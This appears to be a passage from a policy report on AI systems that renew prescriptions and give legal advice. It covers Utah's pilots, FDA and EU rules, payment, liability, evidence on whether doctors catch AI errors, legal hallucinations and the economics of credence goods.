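The last two conditions connect the exemption to the level of automation. A program could be exempt if it reads the record of the woman who takes blood pressure tablets and shows her doctor why it recommends a renewal. If it sends the renewal straight to the pharmacy, no professional receives a recommendation, so the exemption no longer applies. A tool could therefore become a medical device when it leaves prior review, even if its code stays the same.

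Utah's tools have a weaker claim to the exemption than this program because they deal directly with patients. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) confirms that the agency's device policies still apply to patient-facing software that meets the definition of a device. Nolla's app probably fails the first condition at every stage because it scores acne from photographs.

The fourth condition concerns what the doctor can review. If a doctor could inspect the reasons for each recommendation but approves every recommendation without reading them, it isn't clear that the company loses its exemption, because the test depends on what the company intends. Levels of driving automation have the same weakness, since they also depend on the manufacturer's intent.

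In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its interpretation of the third condition. Software that gave one recommendation instead of several options had generally fallen outside the exemption. The agency now intends not to enforce device rules against such software if only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other conditions. Arnold & Porter points out that the FDA does not define this phrase. The change could cover many assistive renewal tools, since a stable patient often has one obvious option, but it does not cover tools that bypass the professional.

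Software that uses weight, smoking, blood pressure and laboratory results to estimate heart risk can currently be exempt from regulation as a medical device, but it loses that exemption if it adds unvalidated inputs or predicts an imminent event, according to Arnall Golden Gregory's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator*. JD Supra's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* reports that the FDA withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software the day after issuing the new guidance.

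Bressman (2026), in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, argues that Doctronic's tool is a device under the FDA's own guidance. Aaron and Robertson (2026), in *The First AI Drug Prescriber*, quote a description of the tool that supports his argument, which refers to an assessment that "mirrors the clinical decision-making process a licensed physician would follow".

Doctronic's executives say the system falls under the practice of medicine, which the states regulate. But in May 2026 the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy found that the company's terms of service denied that its services create a doctor–patient relationship. These positions are hard to reconcile, because if the company is practising medicine on its users, they would seem to be its patients. If it isn't, it looks more like a seller of software for treating disease.

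The FDA has left the question open. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* reports that early in 2026 the agency declined to comment on the pilot and called the issue outside its purview. By July a spokesperson said only that the agency had not authorised any AI chatbots. The FDA may not have seen any documents from Doctronic. The company said in the spring that it had not been in contact with the agency, and in July its executives would not tell The Philadelphia Inquirer whether they had sought permission. The Next Web (2026) observed that Utah's agreement does not require the FDA to be satisfied before the pilot expands.

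Federal law also requires a licensed practitioner to prescribe the drugs, and Public Citizen notes that it is unclear whether a "practitioner" can be something other than a human. A Utah waiver can suspend Utah's rules, but it cannot settle what the word means in federal law. Nolla's prescriptions look conventional to a pharmacy because they carry a clinician's name, but no person writes them, and the name doesn't resolve whether an AI can be a practitioner. A bill in Congress would allow AI systems to prescribe with a state's approval, but it was still in committee in April. Bressman takes the bill as a sign that current law is at best unsettled.

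Bressman would prefer to license clinical AI somewhat as states license doctors, with national entry standards and continued monitoring. Device review works best for narrow tools, such as a program that reads one kind of scan, because testers can measure performance on a finite set of tasks. A chatbot that doses drugs, interprets blood tests and counsels patients has no finite set of tasks to test. Licensing would also make someone responsible for continuing to monitor how the system performs, though a system that can change every month would need more frequent checks than a doctor.

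### Human oversight in European law

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act comes closest to a general duty of human review. It requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary training and authority.

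The Act does not generally require a person to approve each output. Oversight must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting, so reviewing a sample of outputs might be enough for a low-risk renewal but not for a cancer diagnosis. Much medical AI falls under the oversight duty because it is part of a device that needs outside certification. For legal AI, the high-risk list covers systems that help courts interpret facts and apply the law, but generally not a tool that advises a tenant or drafts a creditor's letter.

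These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for the uses on the Act's high-risk list and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The National Law Review reported that an amending law took effect on 27 July 2026 and moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Once the duties apply, authorities will be able to demand documents and logs and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover.

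Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Decisions based on health data need either explicit consent or a legal basis in substantial public interest. A patient who has consented can still ask for a human to intervene and contest the result.

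Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so companies may be able to avoid it by having a doctor approve each decision before it takes effect. The patient would then lose these rights, even if the doctor approved everything without looking. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR’s right* describes the European Data Protection Board's response, which is that the human involvement must be meaningful and the person must be competent and able to change the decision. This guidance does not bind the courts.

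In its SCHUFA ruling of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice treated a credit score as an automated decision because of its effect on lenders' decisions. SCHUFA, a German company, gave lenders a score predicting whether a person would repay a loan. Lenders made the final decision, but they refused almost everyone with a poor score. Earlier that year, an appeal court in Amsterdam had considered Uber's decisions to deactivate drivers' accounts for suspected fraud. Uber said its staff reviewed these decisions, but the court found that their role was little more than symbolic.

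Neither case was about medicine, where a doctor may give much less weight to the software than a lender gives to a credit score. A court would probably have to consider each use separately. In Utah, 99 per cent concordance would help a company pass an approval gate, but if a European court followed SCHUFA closely, a patient could cite the same figure as evidence that the software was making the decisions. The figure alone would prove neither point, because a careful doctor would also agree with very good software. The court would need to know whether the doctor opened the patient's record, how long the review took and whether the doctor had ever overruled the system.

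Data protection authorities can obtain such evidence because they have the power to inspect records and premises. They can impose fines of up to €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover for breaches of Article 22. But their investigations often start with complaints, and a patient who believes that a doctor made the decision has little reason to complain.

### What insurers pay for

Payment can make a level attractive or impractical even if the law stays the same. American billing codes sometimes specify who does the work. For example, three codes for retinal photographs differ mainly in whether clinical staff, a doctor or autonomous software reads the images.

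Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older and disabled people, normally calculates a fee from the clinician's work, the practice's expenses and the cost of liability insurance. When software reads the photographs, the fee includes nothing for a clinician's work, but the practice saves the doctor's time. Assistive software can be harder to pay for. The doctor still has to read the scan and the fee often stays the same, so any benefit to the practice has to come from faster or better work.

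In July 2026 Medicare proposed a new category called Software as a Medical Service. According to Holland & Knight, 21 billing codes for hospital outpatient care would be paid separately from 2027 instead of as part of another procedure. They cover software that interprets electrocardiograms, predicts fracture risk from CT scans and screens the retina for diabetic damage. They include both autonomous screening and risk predictions that a doctor weighs, so being paid under the new category would not in itself depend on a particular amount of human review.

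Holland & Knight also describes a mismatch between payment and cost. Most of the cost of autonomous AI comes before anyone uses it, and each use adds very little. A per-use fee could therefore encourage companies and clinics to run the software more often without a clear benefit to patients. A company paid this way would also profit from dropping prior review, because the doctor's time is one of the few costs that rise with each case.

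Medicare mainly sees claims, and the billing code on a claim can indicate that a doctor interpreted an image but not how carefully. Billing for an interpretation that nobody performed can be fraud, and the government can recover up to three times its losses plus a penalty for each false claim. An auditor can ask for the patient's record, but a signed report looks much the same whether the doctor studied the image or glanced at it.

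Insurers have even less influence over Utah's pilots because patients pay the small fees themselves, leaving insurers no claims to reject. Doctronic charges $4 per renewal, according to Dinsmore, and HealthDay reports that Nolla's app costs about $5 a month, plus the cost of medicines. Existing payment rules also help explain why renewals were appealing to automate. Mello notes that doctors are not paid for renewals that patients request by email.

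### Who is likely to be sued

A state waiver does not prevent a patient from suing, because the state has given up only its own right to punish. According to Holland & Knight, Utah's newer agreements cover administrative enforcement by the state, provide no liability shield and leave the professional standard of care unchanged. The patient is not a party to the agreement, and her negligence claim depends on the duty the doctor or company owed her.

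A company can also try to limit its liability through its terms of service. In May 2026, Doctronic's terms capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. At $4 per renewal, the cap would be $200 for any patient with 50 or fewer renewals in six months. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed that the cap not apply to renewals in the pilot, because Doctronic was in effect exercising the clinical judgment that exposes doctors to malpractice claims.

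Doctronic says it has a malpractice policy for its AI, the first of its kind, according to Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026). The doctor who signs a prescription is normally responsible for mistakes. Mello told Marketplace that courts have not decided whether the company behind an AI system has the same responsibility, mostly because the question has not been brought before them. There is no settled case law on AI prescribing, so the table lists likely defendants under ordinary negligence principles.

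| Human review | Likely main defendant | Likely argument |
|---|---|---|
| Prior review | The doctor who approved the advice, and perhaps the employer | A competent doctor would have noticed the error or asked for more information |
| Retrospective review | The company, and the reviewer if a timely correction could have prevented the harm | The system was unsafe, or the reviewer acted too late |
| Sampling review | The company, and perhaps the clinician named on the prescription | The system was unsafe, or the company checked too few cases |
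| No professional review | The company that offers the service | The company invited people to rely on unsafe advice |

As human review decreases, an injured patient has to prove less about one doctor's mistake and more about the design of the system. This may be harder, because courts have long experience of judging what a competent doctor would have done but no settled standard for software. New European Union product liability rules, due to apply from December 2026, treat software as a product and should allow an injured person to claim for a defect without proving that the maker was negligent. In legal services, the defendant is clearer when named solicitors answer for everything the system produces, as with Garfield.

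A lawsuit can reveal more about actual practice than routine supervision does. A patient's lawyers can demand decision logs, review times and emails about how many cases doctors had to approve each hour, and they can question the doctors under oath. But a lawsuit begins only after someone notices the harm and links it to the advice. The likely damages must also justify the cost of suing, so hundreds of small injuries may never produce a case.

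### When a system moves past its approval

Mello warns of "scope creep" after an AI system's first approval. Once people have accepted the system, she argues, its vendor may be able to change it significantly with less scrutiny than it first received (summarised in TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*). She also writes that if Utah's pilot leads to wider use of AI, someone will need to keep firm control of it (quoted in Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*).

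A model update is probably the easiest change to miss, because the patient and the doctor may see the same screens as before. In the United States, the FDA has had explicit authority since 2022 to approve a plan for future changes together with the device. The company describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one, and what risks each might introduce. Once the plan is approved, the company can make those changes without a new application. For example, a plan for retinal screening software might allow retraining on images from another camera, but diagnosing a second disease would need a new review.

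The FDA judges a company's test plan before the company runs the tests. It doesn't usually watch them being run, so it still depends on the company's records. Software outside device regulation doesn't need such a plan. Doctronic's contract with Utah is looser in this respect than an FDA-style plan, because it permits regular updates without restarting the count of reviewed cases.

Companies may also want to add drugs or tasks. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he imagines the system ordering tests and analysing results, so that doctors could manage thousands more patients. Utah's contracts limit this expansion by defining what each system may do. Nolla, for example, can prescribe only eight skin medicines.

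A list of drugs is fairly easy to enforce because a forbidden drug would appear in the pharmacy's records. Limits on the type of patient are harder to enforce. August AI may renew prescriptions only for "stable adults", but its system assesses the information used to decide who is stable. If an update made the system slightly more likely to classify patients as stable, the prescriptions would list the same drugs, and a regulator would find the change only by examining the patients' cases.

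An app can also drift past its permitted level during a conversation. In December 2024, Utah signed an agreement with ElizaChat, whose app discusses mental health. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence regulatory mitigation agreement with ElizaChat*, the company has 30 days to correct the problem if the app inadvertently has conversations that require a licensed therapist. It must also have a procedure for referring severe cases to trusted adults. The grace period may encourage the company to admit mistakes, but users could receive unlicensed therapy in the meantime, and it helps only if someone reads enough of the conversations to notice the mistakes.

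Human review can decrease even when the contract, the software and the drug list stay the same. *When Silence Signals Safety*, an editorial about AI that checks prescriptions, describes how this could happen in a pharmacy. If software flags the orders it considers risky, a pharmacist may start to treat the absence of a warning as confirmation that an order is correct. The pharmacist still handles every order but relies increasingly on the software to check it.

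Utah's contracts address this only indirectly, through the review schedule and the concordance rates. A doctor who approved every draft unread would still meet the schedule and would raise the concordance rate. To enforce prior review itself, the state would need evidence of what reviewers did, such as which records they opened and how long they spent on them.

The doctor who first prescribed the drug could sometimes notice a bad renewal, but Doctronic does not alert that doctor. According to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026), it leaves patients to tell the doctor themselves, although it sends the renewal to Surescripts, where connected health records can retrieve it. A doctor who stopped the woman's blood pressure tablet last month might therefore learn only at her next appointment that she is still taking it.

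## Do professionals catch the errors they are asked to review?

Prior review protects patients and clients only if the professional notices the system's errors. In experiments, doctors often missed them, even after training in how to use AI critically. Results from working clinics were somewhat better, but clinicians there also ignored a good deal of sound advice. Few studies in either setting test the task that Utah gives its reviewing doctors, who read a finished draft and decide whether to stop it.

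Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output when other evidence shows it is wrong. Researchers first described it in aviation and later found it among doctors who use decision software, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning. When software doesn't flag a drug interaction and a doctor misses it, the cause is automation bias if the doctor would have caught it alone, but ignorance if they had never heard of the interaction. To measure the bias properly, researchers therefore need to know what the same doctor would have decided unaided, and many studies don't include that comparison.

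### When the bias grows

People are more likely to skip their own checks when they have a lot to think about, according to research summarised in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026). The evidence on time pressure is less clear. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment on AI advice in pathology, found automation bias in about 7 per cent of cases. Under time pressure, the bias was no more frequent, but participants' answers moved closer to the software's wrong ones, so their mistakes tended to be worse. With so few cases of bias, the experiment may have been too small to detect a change in frequency.

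Reviewers also come to trust a system that is usually right, and may then accept its errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to sort 50 mammograms into the standard categories of suspicion, with suggestions from what the radiologists believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent.

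Experience helped, but the most experienced readers still got more than half of these mammograms wrong. The product was simulated, and its 30 per cent error rate would be terrible for a real one. It's unclear which way this distorts the result. Frequent errors give readers more chances to become suspicious, so they might trust a better product even more on the rare occasions when it fails.

Language models can give a confident reason for almost anything, so a newer worry is that their fluent explanations may lead professionals to accept errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes this effect as plausible but reports finding no study that tested it directly. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) comes fairly close to a direct test. In it, 46 doctors answered medical questions alone and then with a language model, and their accuracy rose from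 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. That is a large benefit, about 87 more correct answers out of 736.

However, doctors who had been right often abandoned their answer when a source seemed to support the model's wrong one. They kept their own answer only 35 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent when no source seemed to support the model's. Doctors were also much more willing to accept correct advice when a source seemed to support it (77 per cent, up from 34). Since the doctors judged whether a source supported the answer, some of them may have been persuaded first and then read the source generously. Even so, the result gives some reason to doubt that citations will make AI advice easier to check.

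Visual explanations may not help much either. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and adding visual explanations did not remove the effect.

### Trained doctors and planted errors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations as well as the usual references. Half the doctors, chosen at random, got the recommendations unaltered, while the other half got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. About 70 per cent of the doctors in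 both groups consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician.

Three doctors then graded the reasoning without knowing which group each participant was in. The average score was 84.9 per cent with unaltered advice and 73.3 per cent with flawed advice. The preferred diagnosis was correct in 90.5 per cent of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1 per cent with flawed advice.

These averages include the three cases in which both groups received sound advice. If the two groups did equally well on those, the doctors given flawed advice reached the right diagnosis in about 62 per cent of the cases with a planted error.

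The trial had no group that worked without AI, so it can't distinguish between two possible causes of wrong diagnoses. Some doctors may have abandoned a correct diagnosis because ChatGPT contradicted it, which is automation bias. Others may never have known the answer and lacked the help that the first group got. The remedies differ, because a warning to be sceptical does not help a doctor who does not know the answer.

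Similar mistakes have reached real patients. *Black Box Warning* describes a study of electrocardiograms that a computer had wrongly read as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and 10 per cent of cases led to unnecessary drugs for heart rhythm and blood clotting.

A recent trial in pathology is much more favourable. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists assessed lung tissue with and without an AI program. The program was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings (2.3 per cent), and only 12 readings met the strict definition of harm from adopting an AI error. The paper reports this as 0.2 per cent of all readings, which is 10 per cent of the program's errors. A regulator should prefer the second figure, since the pathologist is there to catch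 the program's errors. Even 10 per cent is probably too low as an estimate of how many errors got through, because it excludes those the pathologist would have made unaided.

### Doctors who overrule good advice

A reviewer can also do damage by rejecting correct output. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 doctors trained in family, internal or emergency medicine diagnosed up to six written cases in an hour. Half of the doctors had access to GPT-4.

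*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that doctors' median diagnostic score was 76 per cent with the model and 74 per cent without it, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it, yet the doctors gained almost nothing from having access to it.

Later trials had somewhat better results. According to *AI Consilium*, doctors who used GPT-4 to plan treatment scored higher than doctors without it but took longer. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, AI improved diagnosis whether it gave the first opinion or the second. Doctors working with the AI did not reliably outperform the AI alone in either trial.

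This gives some support to Philip Young of Garfield.Law, who suspects that the human in the loop may add more risk than benefit. But written cases make the software look better than it is, because someone has already collected the relevant facts. In Utah, the reviewing doctors questioned some renewals because they wanted more information, which doctors cannot ask for in an experiment of this kind.

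Doctors in ordinary practice may also copy AI advice less than the experiments suggest. Tao and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, studied a chatbot that patients used before a consultation. They tried to tell from the doctors' notes which doctors had received the chatbot's help, and did little better than chance. They took this as strong evidence that doctors were not adopting its assessments directly. It is weaker evidence that doctors would catch the chatbot's mistakes, because doctors who ignored it completely would have written the same notes.

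### Warnings at Penda Health

Penda Health runs clinics in and around Nairobi, staffed mainly by clinical officers. These officers train for three years, complete an internship and then treat patients without a doctor present. Penda's software, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check their work. The clinician drafts and the software reviews, which reverses the roles in Utah's pilots. The studies of AI Consult therefore test prior review indirectly, but they are unusually large and involve real patients.

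In the first version, clinicians pressed a button to ask for feedback. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), a panel of doctors examined 1,469 records from July to September 2024. The advice agreed with local guidelines in 99 per cent of cases, but the panel judged that 115 responses contained a harmful recommendation, most often an unsuitable drug. Clinicians fully adopted 25 of these recommendations, partly adopted 42 and did not act on 48. Follow-up found no patient harmed as a result.

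The clinicians changed nothing in response to the software in 62 per cent of the records, so they were not following it blindly. But they were poor at choosing which recommendations to follow, and adopted more than half of the harmful ones at least in part. The panel had safety concerns about 547 of the clinicians' original notes, yet the software helped to remove a risk in only 118 records.

Penda's own quality team had earlier audited 100 random cases from the same version and found no unsafe advice. If 7.8 per cent of responses were harmful, as the later panel judged, a sample of 100 would contain about eight, and the chance of finding none would be well under one in a thousand. The two groups must have applied different standards or seen different advice. The choice of reviewers can evidently matter as much as the number of cases, so there is reason to be cautious about the Utah figures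 that came from Doctronic's own doctors.

The second version checked every visit automatically. A green tick meant no concern, clinicians could choose whether to open a yellow bell, and a red warning stayed on the screen until they acknowledged it. Penda randomly assigned clinicians within each of 15 clinics to work with or without the tool. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) compared 39,849 of their visits in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*. Independent doctors rated a sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. Clinicians with the tool made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors.

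At first, the warnings made little difference. In both groups, 35 to 40 per cent of visits ended with a red warning unresolved, although clinicians in the comparison group could not see the warnings. Penda then made the software faster, asked respected colleagues at each clinic to promote it, and showed clinicians how their record compared with their peers'. The share of visits with an unresolved warning fell to 20 per cent in the group with the tool and stayed at about 40 per cent in the comparison group. The fall in treatment errors was 4 per cent in the first month, which could have been chance, and 13 per cent after these changes.

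OpenAI funded this study, took part in the analysis and selected the doctors who rated the visits. Those doctors often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error. Agreement between pairs of them ranged from 0.22 to 0.29, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The doctors found a treatment error in about a third of the visits where the software's last verdict on treatment was green, so a clinician who took green as confirmation would have been wrong quite often.

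*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports the later randomised trial, which measured whether patients got better. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers between April and July 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 per cent of patients in the group with the tool and 2.0 per cent in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimate slightly favoured the tool, but it was compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Clinicians with the tool wrote better notes, with more appropriate diagnoses and treatment plans.

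An expert panel also examined 1,000 red warnings from this trial. It rated 92 per cent as safe and appropriate, or mostly so, and 4 per cent as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel thought the clinician's response was justified in only 284 cases. Because nearly all of the advice was sound, most of the unjustified responses were probably failures to act on a good warning. The trial added no incentives to use the tool, whereas the earlier study included coaching.

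A good warning can matter a great deal to one patient. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer, Njeri, who heard a whoosh in an infant's heart, a possible sign of a defect. She credited AI Consult and said she would have missed the sound on any other day. A specialist confirmed the defect.

### Does routine use weaken the reviewer?

A reviewer needs the skill to do the task alone, and people can lose a skill they stop practising. Much of the concern about this loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI programs can mark suspected growths on the screen during the examination.

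Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), studied 1,443 patients at four Polish centres that had introduced such a program. They looked only at colonoscopies performed without AI, in the three months before the program was introduced and the three months after. Doctors found an adenoma in 28.4 per cent of these examinations before and 22.4 per cent after, HMP Global Learning Network reports, a fall of 6 percentage points with a margin of uncertainty from 1.6 to 10.5. The program's own mistakes cannot explain the fall, because it was off in all of these examinations.

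Another change in those months might explain the result, although the analysis took account of patients' age and sex. According to Scimex, the researchers stress this limit of an observational study. They also measured how doctors performed without AI, which is different from how well they notice its errors. Other evidence points the opposite way. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about a study by Okumura and colleagues, calls the findings on AI-assisted colonoscopy a reassuring signal.

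Penda's clinicians also seem to have learned from their software. Korom and colleagues report that the share of visits in which the software's first check produced a red warning fell from 45 to 35 per cent among clinicians who had the software, but stayed between 45 and 50 per cent among those who didn't. The clinicians who had it were apparently avoiding mistakes before any warning appeared.

One possible explanation is that Penda's clinicians did the work first and then received criticism, whereas a program that marks growths during a colonoscopy does part of the searching for the doctor. Nobody has tested this by comparing the two arrangements directly. If it is right, doctors who routinely approve finished drafts have more reason to worry about their skills than doctors who write their own drafts and have software correct them.

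### Invented cases and misread cases

In law, much of the evidence comes from mistakes that reached a judge. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of court decisions about material that AI invented. By 10 October 2026 it contained 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to the legal software company Vaquill. The total on 4 June was 1,545, according to *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026), so the database grew by about five cases a day between those dates.

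Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, generally includes a case only if the court found or implied that a party relied on invented material, although he makes some exceptions where AI use was alleged but never confirmed. The database does not give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings contained AI-drafted text that was correct. The recent growth in cases could come from more use of AI, more alert judges or both. Many entries also involve people who represented themselves and had no lawyer to review their filings.

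The entries that do involve lawyers are still hard to excuse, because an invented case is about the easiest error in legal work to catch. The reviewer can look up the citation in a legal database in a minute or two, without making any legal judgment. The American Bar Association's Opinion 512 already tells lawyers to check the citations in court filings, so a lawyer who files an invented case has usually skipped the check.

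When the AI misreads a real case, the error is much harder to catch. Suppose a tenant's lawyer asks an AI tool whether an undated eviction notice is valid. The tool answers that it is void and cites an appeal decision. She looks it up and finds that the name, court and year are right, and that the case did concern an undated notice. But the sentence the tool relied on comes from a dissenting judge. To discover this, she has to read the decision and work out which reasons determined the result. She also has to compare the facts with her client's and check that no later court has overruled the decision. Checking the answer therefore takes most of the research that the tool was supposed to save her.

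*AI Hallucinations Dominate as the Key Challenge in Legal Cases*, a student analysis of 342 entries in Charlotin's database, found invented cases or citations in 91 per cent of them. It counted false quotations and misrepresented cases separately, and many entries contained more than one kind of error. The high share of invented cases partly reflects which errors AI makes, but probably also which errors judges and opponents can most easily prove. A misreading can pass for the kind of weak argument that lawyers also make without AI.

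Legal research tools look up real documents before they write an answer, which should make invented cases rarer. They still hallucinate at rates of 17 to 33 per cent, according to a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). The products have had time to improve since those figures were measured. But if a tool finds real cases and then misreports them, a quick check of the citation will miss most of the remaining errors. The reviewing lawyer would have fewer errors to find, but finding each one would take longer.

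Courts have concentrated on whether citations are real, which is easier to check than whether they support the argument. UNC Law Library describes a change to one state's court rules that would require filers to verify that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited". A lawyer could arguably satisfy this rule by citing a real case that does not support her argument. The Solicitors Regulation Authority avoided the problem for Garfield by not allowing the system to propose case law.

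### Where review worked and where it failed

The clearest successes came when the reviewer could check a specific point against something independent of the software. Njeri could listen to the infant's heart, and a lawyer can look up a citation. But independent evidence is not always enough. The radiologists in Dratsch's experiment had the mammograms in front of them and still followed wrong suggestions, while the lung pathologists, who could see the tissue, mostly resisted them. The pathologists' software was right far more often, so a high error rate does not by itself make reviewers more careful. The two tasks may also have differed in how much room they left for judgement, and a suggestion can easily sway a reader who is hesitating between two neighbouring categories.

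In early tests at Penda, the software checked a case only when the patient was about to leave for the pharmacy or the laboratory. By then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and was uncomfortable taking it back, so Penda moved the checks earlier. It also found that clinicians began to ignore warnings when there were too many. Forming an opinion before seeing the software's answer probably helps too, but the 46 doctors who first answered medical questions alone still gave up many correct answers when the model offered a convincing source.

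Penda also measured how its clinicians responded to each warning and coached those who ignored warnings. This worked, but the method does not transfer easily to the review of AI drafts. A clinician can lower her count of unresolved red warnings by following all of them, including the few that are unsafe. The useful measure for a doctor who reviews drafts is how often she stops a wrong one, and someone can calculate this only if they already know which drafts are wrong.

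The doctors who review drafts in Utah work in conditions closer to those in which review failed. Most of the drafts they read are probably fine, and much of the information in each draft comes from answers the patient gave to the system that wrote it.

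## Can patients and clients tell when the advice is wrong?

Patients and clients usually can't tell when the advice is wrong. In experiments, lay people rated doubtful medical answers from an AI about as highly as doctors' answers. They were also about as likely to follow an AI adviser that had always been wrong as one that had always been right, unless someone told them the correct answers. Each reduction in professional review therefore leaves more of the checking to patients and clients, who are poorly equipped to do it.

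### Why buyers cannot judge advice

A buyer can judge a shirt before paying for it and a restaurant meal after eating it. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added a third kind of purchase, the credence good, whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using it.

Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, describe a customer who doesn't know which service she needs and can see afterwards only whether her problem has gone away. An expert can exploit this by providing too little (undertreatment), providing too much (overtreatment), or charging for something she never received (overcharging).

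All three could happen to the woman who renews her blood pressure tablets online. The service would undertreat her if it skipped a blood test she needs, overtreat her if it renewed a second drug she no longer needs, and overcharge her if she paid for a doctor's review and no doctor opened her file. The review is also a credence good, because she cannot tell whether it took place.

Advice can be even harder to judge than Dulleck and Kerschbamer's definition implies, because the customer may not be able to tell whether the problem has gone away. Some blood pressure drugs can harm some patients' kidneys, so the woman's readings may look excellent for months while her kidneys get worse, and she may feel nothing. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck et al.) mentions a second definition in the literature, which covers anything whose quality is expensive to judge after purchase, such as organic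 food.

A contract can fail in a similar way. Suppose two friends open a bakery and use an AI tool to draft their partnership agreement. One clause lets either partner buy the other out "at a fair price" without specifying who sets the price if they disagree. The clause reads well, and the omission causes no harm until one of them wants to leave six years later.

The economic theory is mainly about dishonest experts, who know what the customer needs and may lie about it. Dulleck and Kerschbamer set aside differences in ability. This limits how far the theory applies to AI, because an AI system with no motive to cheat can still miss a failing kidney. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) models a market in which customers can see that an AI expert aims to maximise the combined benefit to buyer and seller. It predicts that customers would no longer expect undertreatment, though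 they would still be overcharged.

### Licensing, liability and reputation

Licensing leaves clients with less to judge for themselves, because someone else has tested the adviser. *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (Escher, Elliott and colleagues, 2026) lists what an American client gets with a lawyer's licence: minimum standards of competence and character, duties of loyalty and confidentiality, a disciplinary system and the possibility of a malpractice claim. These protections generally don't apply when a non-lawyer gives the advice. The minimum standards matter most for the bakery partners because, unlike discipline and malpractice claims, they offer some protection against mistakes that clients never notice.

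In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model, liability prevents undertreatment if the customer can prove the bad result, but it does much less if the damage looks like the ordinary course of an illness. The model's alternative is to let the customer verify which service she received. In their example, she asks a mechanic to put the replaced part in the boot of the car. For a prescription, the equivalent might be a record showing that a doctor opened the patient's file. This would reveal if the doctor had skipped the review, but the patient still couldn't tell whether the doctor's conclusion was right.

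Balafoutas (2020) lists reputation, competition and second opinions among the forces that can discipline experts. Reputation works only if earlier customers found out how good their advice was. A second opinion has to come from an independent adviser. Escher and colleagues cite research finding that lay people who use chatbots for legal questions often skip this check or ask another chatbot. The second chatbot may well make the same mistake as the first.

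Satisfaction scores have the same weakness as reputation. Doctronic's agreement with Utah makes customer satisfaction a benchmark in the sampling stage, but patients are much better at judging whether the service was quick and clear than whether the treatment was right. *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts* (2001) points out that a patient is fine after losing a healthy appendix, while a tooth can ache even though the dentist did everything necessary at the last check-up. Patients may therefore be grateful for unnecessary surgery or complain about a dentist who treated them correctly.

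Complaints can even push a programme in the wrong direction. A patient has an obvious reason to complain when the system refuses to renew her prescription, even if the refusal protects her kidneys, but she is probably pleased if she gets a harmful renewal in two minutes. A company could therefore improve its scores by refusing fewer renewals.

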